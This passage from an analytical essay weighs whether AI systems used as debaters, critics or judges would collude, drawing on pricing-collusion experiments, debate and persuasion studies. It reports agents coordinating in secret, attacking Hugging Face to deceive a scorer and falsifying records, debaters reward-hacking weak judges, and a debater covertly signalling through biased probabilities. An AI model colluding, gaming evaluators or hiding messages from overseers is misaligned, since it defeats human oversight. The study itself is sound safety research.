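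European empires did divide much of Africa in this way while remaining rivals. The analogy shows that hostility between strong parties doesn't protect a weak one, but it is less clear that the analogy fits a forum. The tribe couldn't decide how often the two powers met, read the minutes or choose the ambassadors, whereas a forum's designers can do the equivalent, at least while the systems act only inside the forum. The analogy fits better once the systems manage power grids and supply chains and deal with each other all day.

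People can also offer some bargains without understanding the systems. When the panel rewards proof that the plants are harmful, it needs to check only the proof, not the motives of the system that supplies it. The systems have to trust the panel, and the panel could make that easier by writing the reward into law. This doesn't break a pact as firm as the one between Tennenholtz's programs, but it gives people some part in the bargaining.

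The third premise also assumes that none of the systems cares about people. If one of the twenty did, even imperfectly, it could demand something for them as a condition of joining the deal. Two systems with different flaws might even correct each other. For example, if one wanted to preserve people in misery and another wanted to preserve them in constant bliss, they might compromise by leaving people as they are. How much this would help depends on how many systems cared and how much bargaining power they had.

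### Drexler's reply

Drexler thinks that whether intelligent systems collude depends on their circumstances, which designers can choose, so he objects to treating collusion as inevitable. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates an argument from his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a forum.

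| Easier | Harder | What a forum could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Give each proposal many critics |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Let any critic take an objection to the panel |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Train proposers and critics separately |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Show critics the proposal but not each other's messages |
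| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited visibility | Start each session without memory of the last |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Little shared knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

Many of these measures would be useful even if collusion weren't a concern. A panel would still want several proposals to choose from and critics with different expertise. Drexler therefore expects designers to find the measures practical.

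How much extra critics help depends on how diverse they are. Suppose each critic that knows about the plants has a 90% chance of staying silent. If the critics are independent, two will both stay silent 81% of the time, but twenty will all stay silent only 12% of the time. Now suppose that half the time something they share, such as their training data, makes them all act alike. The chance that all twenty stay silent is then 51%, and adding more critics cannot bring it below 45%.

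Yudkowsky's systems wouldn't be independent at all, because each would stay silent expecting the others to do the same. *A Common Sense Argument* gives a reason to expect this: better reasoners become more alike, since they are all trying to predict the same world. But two systems that reason equally well can still want different things and know different facts. To predict whether system I will stay silent, system H has to know I's goals and what I has been told, and the measures in the last two rows of the table would keep much of that from H. Drexler adds that a very capable system might infer that others like it exist, but it would also infer that some are unlike it and have the job of catching it, so it might conclude that collusion was too risky.

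Drexler also questions whether the systems need to be agents with plans of their own. He proposes an "agency architecture", modelled on how human organisations divide work. Some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and people use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised systems then carry it out in small steps, while separate ones monitor budgets and compliance and report to people. A system that answers one question and stops may have no use for a share of a future gain. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes similar hopes, including systems with only short-term goals, and checks and balances among systems that wouldn't be safe alone.

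An AI critic can't have as narrow a job as an AI engineer, because detecting deception requires reasoning about what other minds are trying to do. Yudkowsky would rather have a system that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He considers a group of systems built to expose each other's deceptions more dangerous, because they would have to become good at thinking about deception.

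The two also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Drexler claims that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that fails to prevent it doesn't refute him. He says that dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem, not a remark about what smart entities would do. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof. He grants that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector, but doubts that current training methods would find it. Drexler's standard seems right for deciding whether to research these designs. But a panel about to make an irreversible decision has to know that its own forum is safe, not only that some safe design exists.

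### Training for competition

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky gives too much weight to what the systems would want. He argues that developers can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. In Christiano's view, Yudkowsky has to show both that AI systems will cooperate with each other and that the behaviour developers can select for through training won't work as a check.

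Exploration hacking is a problem here too, since training can't reinforce an objection that a system never raises. People also have to recognise a compelling objection. Still, to collude, a system would have to withhold objections throughout training, not just once in a forum, and it would lose reward each time.

### Two debaters or a large ensemble

Some people who find Drexler convincing still agree with Yudkowsky about debate. They expect collusion between two unconstrained debaters to become almost certain as the systems approach superintelligence, but think that large, carefully designed groups might avoid it. Drexler's conditions support this view. A debate has only two participants, often copies of one model, and each sees everything the other says. Duclaux and colleagues also list debate among the methods that collusion would undermine. In debate's favour, the debaters have opposed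 rewards, and either can ruin the collusion by speaking up.

A designer can also make sure that an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the systems' honesty. Suppose an AI system suggests repair schedules for the power lines, and an ordinary program checks that each one keeps every hospital supplied. A system that colludes could slow the search or hide a better schedule, but the program would reject any schedule that cut off a hospital. This works only where people can write the check in advance, which they could do for the repair schedule but not for a choice between supplying factories and supplying homes.

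### What would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky's full argument concerns systems with stable, long-range objectives, because only those would give up a reward now for a share of the future. Other forms of coordination need much less. H, I and G could keep quiet about the plants without communicating, merely because they all like plan D. Duclaux and colleagues point to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and worked together to trick the evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently against their individual interests. Those agents came from one developer and could exchange messages, so they met several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Their behaviour is weak evidence about how a diverse group with restricted channels would act, but it suggests that systems can act together without superhuman abilities or proofs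 about each other's code.

The most useful test would keep a forum's design fixed while the systems became more capable. Yudkowsky's second premise would be much weaker if separately trained systems continued to expose each other even as they became better at predicting each other and when they all stood to gain from silence. Drexler's position would be weaker if collusion stayed just as common when designers added critics, varied their training and limited what they knew, or if systems trained for single tasks began to protect aims beyond those tasks.

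Widespread collusion in a diverse group of present systems would be evidence against Drexler's view, but its absence would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he already accepts that weaker systems may fail to cooperate. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because his predictions often apply only from some later point. To make his prediction about collusion testable, Yudkowsky would have to say how capable systems must be before he expects them to cooperate.

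## Evidence on whether AI systems collude or err together

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The evidence on present systems comes from simulated markets, an incident in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission, and tests of how often models make the same mistakes.

### Sellers that hold back

Sellers in a market face a prisoner's dilemma like the one H and I face when the panel rewards proof of harm. Each seller can gain by undercutting the others, but all earn more, at buyers' expense, if none does. Economists compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, which sellers would charge at the equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price, which would maximise their combined profit. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

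Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, was told to maximise long-run profit, and couldn't exchange messages with the other. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. When the instructions instead stressed profit a second time, prices were higher still and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

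To find out why, the researchers searched the plans that the models wrote between rounds. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again, and it set substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

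The result has also held with a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit, and prices averaged 1.79. They had found similar behaviour in auctions with GPT-4. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions mentioned that low bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that high bids win more often.

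A few words in a delegate's brief might therefore determine how hard it competes. Asking the delegate whether it would collude wouldn't reveal much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

### How the design of the market matters

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the sellers at a time, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

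| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

These results support several of Drexler's conditions. Short-sighted sellers behaved competitively, which is encouraging for a forum that meets once, with delegates who have no memory of earlier sessions. Unequal information also reduced collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

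A mild instruction may not be enough to make a system short-sighted, though. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often.

Adding sellers isn't a reliable remedy either. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the price rise almost disappeared with five sellers, but it was larger with three than with two. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Prices still stayed above the competitive level, mostly because the leading firms cut their output.

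The information AI systems receive and the way they respond can matter as much as the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In such a market, simpler learning algorithms usually end up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they set one price per round and saw the full record of their rival's prices. When they saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers conclude that examining a model and its instructions isn't enough to predict how it will price.

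A forum could likewise show its delegates less of what the others have done. But a debater has to see its opponent's argument to refute it, so a debate can't withhold as much information as a market can.

### Mixing models from different developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models from different developers compete harder than copies of the same model, as a designer might expect if systems collude because they reason alike. It used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. All four used the same model in some markets, two used one model and two another in others, and each used a different model in the rest. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations of models 20 times. The index in the table is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the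 monopoly profit.

| Models in the market | Index | Average of the same models in unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
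| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with all four models scored well below the average of the unmixed markets, but even this result is uncertain. In Lee's test, a difference this large had a 1.7% probability of arising by chance, or 11.7% after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

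A low index doesn't always mean competition, either. GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted above what a successful cartel or monopoly would charge, which drove customers away.

After the first 30 rounds, prices seem to have stayed high more because of inertia than because the sellers enforced a pact. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept to the monopoly price of 2.05 would have raised its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet in those later rounds, Gemini changed its price only 8% of the time and Claude only 3%. They also seldom retaliated. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Inertia might also keep a delegate from challenging its rivals, even when a challenge would benefit it.

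Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google chose how much to produce. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

All these sellers had been instructed to make money but not trained to pursue one firm's profit, so they were playing a role, like the delegates in most experiments on AI deliberation. They also met hundreds of times, whereas a panel may decide about the diesel plants only once. So although the experiments show that models can fail to compete even when they don't communicate, we can't tell from them how often delegates in a forum would do so.

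### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The sellers could not communicate with each other, but Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could send messages and used them to collude. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how far such coordination can go when agents find an unintended way to communicate.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. On 8 July, one of these agents asked for help on a system it shared with other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there.

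Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

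The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have passed by just submitting the data.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of those assignments on. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. They may often have given up little by doing so, even though it looks like self-sacrifice. Recruiters for these experiments looked for agents with little computing budget left, and told one of them that it had no score left to lose.

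Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they expected the research to be useful to many agents and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. In Drexler's argument, one defector can ruin a conspiracy, but only if it has a way to warn people and uses it.

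This shows that a forum's designers have to test whether the delegates are really isolated. Drexler recommends few and limited channels, and OpenAI had intended to provide none at all. The designers also have to protect the transcript. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records that METR examined contained actions the agents had falsified, though every case found was a small trial. Researchers have also found that language models have some ability to pass each other messages that a human reader wouldn't notice, so even an accurate transcript can't prove that the delegates didn't collude.

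The incident is much weaker evidence on whether rivals would cooperate. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and nearly all the rest on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. The agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test, one agent's success did not hurt another's chances, and none stood to gain by exposing the rest. Their situation resembled the case in which H, I and G all prefer plan D, rather than a dispute in which H and I prefer plans A and C respectively.

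Using systems from different developers may not prevent this kind of coordination, however. METR mentions reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Those reports suggest the behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but they don't show agents from competing companies working together.

### AI systems that judge other AI systems

A panel that can't read 70,000 messages might ask another AI system to summarise them. METR's investigators had to do this, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

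In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The model that reviewed the record of this didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model look again, it suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

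This could be a kind of loyalty, or it could be ordinary bad judgement. METR found no specific sign that the model had understated the deception on purpose, though it couldn't rule this out. The investigators also thought different instructions would have avoided some of the problems.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested AI judges on a wide range of models from several developers and found that the judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This suggests how a judge can favour another model without any loyalty to it. A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the wrong answer as right. A forum that uses an AI system to check the delegates' claims should therefore choose one that tends to make different mistakes from theirs, which may not be the most accurate one.

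### Mistakes that several systems share

Suppose H, I and G all learned from the same outdated report that the diesel plants are harmless. None of them would mention the harm, and to the panel this would look the same as collusion. Rewarding the first system to reveal the harm might break up collusion, but it does nothing if no system knows of it. New air measurements could help in either case.

To see how much shared errors matter, suppose a panel asks three AI judges a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. Each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

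The middle row of the table covers judges that give identical answers half the time, because of something they share, and answer independently otherwise.

| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared half the time | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Identical | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Shared errors make agreement more common and less informative, so a panel that sees three systems agree may become too confident. As with Drexler's critics, adding judges doesn't solve this. If judges share their answers half the time, no number of them can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

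A majority can do worse than a single judge. If each of three judges were right 80% of the time, but whenever one was wrong exactly one other was wrong too, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. They were also more correlated between models that were individually more accurate.

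That last result is a problem for a forum, which needs delegates that are both capable and different from each other. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes become more similar. The models may share a flaw, or better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. In either case, two delegates that choose the same wrong answer won't correct each other.

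### How far separate training helps

Using systems from different developers removes one source of shared error, but developers train on much of the same public text, and more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Separate training seems to help even less against tacit collusion. In Lee's markets, the choice of models mattered more than whether they came from different companies. Replacing half of the Claude sellers with Gemini raised the index from 0.79 to 0.92, while replacing half of them with DeepSeek lowered it to 0.33.

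A panel would therefore do better to test how independent its own delegates are. It could give two of them 500 questions with known answers. If each gets 20% wrong and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 20 questions, while identical systems would both be wrong on 100. Some overlap would arise because certain questions are hard, so the panel should also check how often the two give the same wrong answer. The test would estimate how often the delegates err together on similar questions, but it couldn't show whether they would stay silent when that benefited them.

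That would require an experiment with capable systems that different developers have trained towards opposed objectives, and that have real stakes in what a panel decides. None of these studies comes close. In the power shortage example, developers would train H to protect health and I to protect industry, and would reward each system according to the plan the panel chose, not how well the system played its part. Some cases would include an option such as plan D, which every delegate prefers but which harms people who have no delegate.

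The researchers would first need to establish that the systems knew about the harm, perhaps by questioning copies from before this training, which would have no stake in the answer. They could then compare how often the panel learned of the harm when one delegate gained by revealing it and when all of them gained by silence. To measure how much separate training adds, they could run each case with systems from one developer and again with systems from several. They could also vary whether the delegates could communicate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and whether they expected to meet again, since short-sighted sellers competed harder than patient ones. If separately trained systems revealed the harm even when all of them preferred plan D, that would be the first direct evidence that a forum can expose a harm that every delegate has reason to hide.

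## Whether human judges can tell sound arguments from persuasive ones

If one delegate reveals that the diesel plants are harmful and a rival denies it, the panel has to decide which of them to believe. The theorems about debate either assume that judges make no mistakes or define the judges' answers as correct, so only experiments can show how often real judges are right.

The accuracy the panel needs depends on what it could do without the debate. Suppose it thinks harm is as likely as not, and plans to choose D if the debate convinces it that the plants are harmless and B otherwise. If it reaches the right conclusion with probability a whether or not the plants are harmful, its average utility is 4 + 3a. It would get 6 by ignoring the debate and choosing B, so the debate is worth holding only if a is more than two thirds.

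### The first experiments

The judge in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits was an image classifier. Later researchers used people as judges and gave them hard questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. They let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judge. They compared debate with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with a single human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

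In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, language models debated each other, again with the text hidden, and human judges answered up to 88% of questions correctly. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges heard from a single adviser instead. They agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right, and so made more mistakes.

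Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used AI judges and included mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the gains on reading questions also shrink when the judge can see the text. So some of the early success probably came from debaters giving the judge evidence the judge lacked. That is useful to a panel without the hospital records, but it doesn't show that debate helps people weigh evidence they already have.

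### Human judges with opinions of their own

People on a real panel will have opinions before the debate starts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

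*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Unlike the judges in the COVID-19 study, each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their answer.

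| Study and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. Among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study who started with the wrong answer, 43% switched to the right one after a debate and 42% after hearing a single adviser. But among those who started with the right answer, only 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from giving up correct answers. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was only 4.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

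The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that people with a false general belief would tend to pick the false statement, so accuracy started below 50%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. After the sessions, people who saw a debate were about 9 percentage points more accurate than those who heard a single adviser, but with only around 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

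After the debate, the researchers also asked some judges about a different question on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the others. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn carries over to related questions. However, the plausible range runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with no effect.

Judges were somewhat more likely to be right when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of their experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

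People in the COVID-19 study were generally overconfident. Rahman and colleagues assessed their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and did worse after hearing a single adviser, scoring 0.335.

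If the panel in the power shortage were right 57.6% of the time, following the debate would give it 5.7 on average, less than the 6 it gets by choosing B. At 70.1%, it would get 6.1. Accuracy on other questions is only a rough guide to accuracy on this one, but debate may be worth little to a panel that already has a safe option.

### AI judges

AI judges are cheap and sometimes do better than people, so a panel might be tempted to let one judge the debate. In the COVID-19 study, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves, though this may be because the copies already knew more of the answers. When GPT-4o wasn't imitating a participant, it was right only 69.8% of the time.

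The newer results are mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models were already accurate, probably because the facts were in their training data, so the debates could add little.

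Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

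In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two, where the judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic took part and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But a human panel could easily make the same mistake with a confident critic, especially when checking takes hours.

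### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions, but advocates of debate want systems trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more answers while the share that were correct fell.

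The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected the solution. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts close to their initial reliability for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more than the extra two points, because on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

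The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's replies to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long replies. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, but the solver then began using bold type, capital letters and accusations.

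Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't prevent this behaviour either. In that version, the critic's reward still came from attacking solutions, so it learned to nitpick as much as a critic with openly adversarial instructions. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

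These results complicate the idea of having separate systems, trained only to win, argue about the diesel plants. Such systems would have no stake in plan D, but their training would strongly reward them for finding whatever persuades the panel. The tricks that work on a small language model may not work on people, but people have other weaknesses.

### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

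| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

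The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved.

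Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). A panel therefore can't rely on its own sense of when someone is misleading it.

People lose little by changing an opinion, so the researchers also tested whether they would give away money. In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

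### Whether opposed persuaders cancel out

Each conversation in these experiments involved only one persuader, whereas a forum would have at least two. If the effects of two equally persuasive systems cancelled out, the panel would keep its original views, so it would be protected from manipulation but would learn nothing.

In the COVID-19 and technology debates, copies of one model argued both sides, so neither side had an advantage in skill. Judges moved towards the truth on average, which suggests that the debater with the true answer had an edge. Neither study varied the debaters' skill, so we can't infer from them how large a difference in skill would overcome that edge.

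Tactics may be able to overcome it. The solver and critic in the mathematics experiment were also copies of one model, but the critic almost always won when it could write without a length limit, even against correct solutions. If the number of claims matters in a debate as it does in a conversation, a debater that can invent claims also has an advantage over one that has to find evidence.

A panel could test for differences in skill by holding the debate twice, with the two systems switching sides the second time. If one system wins both times, the panel is probably responding to its skill. An answer that wins both times has better support, though both systems could share a false belief about the facts. The test requires debaters with no stake in the outcome, because H wouldn't argue equally hard for and against plan D.

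### Trade-offs without a right answer

We can't use accuracy to measure how well people judge a trade-off, because there is no agreed correct answer to a question like how much harm to a town is worth accepting to keep factories open. We also can't safely assume that results from mathematics carry over to such questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder there to distinguish sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

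In the experiments on British policy, which come closest to this situation, AI systems moved opinions by about 13% of the scale. Suppose a panel would deduct 3 points from plan D for harm to the town, on a scale from 0 to 10. A shift of the same size in plan D's favor would reduce the deduction to 1.7 points. Plan D becomes the best choice at any deduction below 2, so one conversation could change the decision even if the facts stayed the same.

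Most of that change might not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel that votes immediately after hearing the delegates may therefore make a permanent decision based on opinions its members won't hold a year later. The panel could vote again after a delay, but not if the factories need power that night.

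A developer can also bias a debate about values unintentionally. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for positions that match their beliefs. If both debaters came from a model that leaned towards protecting industry, the one defending the factories might argue its case better, even though both had the same instructions.

The panel can at least check whether its judgement depends on things that shouldn't matter, by hearing the same arguments in a different order or from different systems and seeing whether it still deducts about the same number of points. If the number changes with the order of speakers, the panel hasn't really settled on a view, though a stable judgement may still be a bad one.

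### Steering the judge with a winning argument

Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may come away with a slanted view of something else. Holland and colleagues describe a debater with two aims. Its task objective is to win, and its latent objective is some other effect of what it tells the judge. The debater tries to maximise

task objective + λ × latent objective

where λ is the importance of the second aim. It considers only strategies that still win often enough.

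In one example, debaters argue over whether a bridge is unsafe, and one of them also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If there are many ways to prove that the bridge is unsafe, that debater can choose the evidence that points towards poor maintenance. The judge has no reason to object, because the evidence is sound and the verdict is correct, but the choice of evidence may affect whom the judge later blames.

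Holland and colleagues calculate how much a debater can reveal this way in doubly-efficient debate, where debater A states a probability for each step of a long argument and debater B can stop the debate if a probability looks wrong. A can signal the answer to another yes-or-no question by adding a small bias Δ to every probability for "yes" and subtracting Δ for "no". Both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples, so B can't tell a small bias from ordinary error, and B loses if it stops the debate without good reason.

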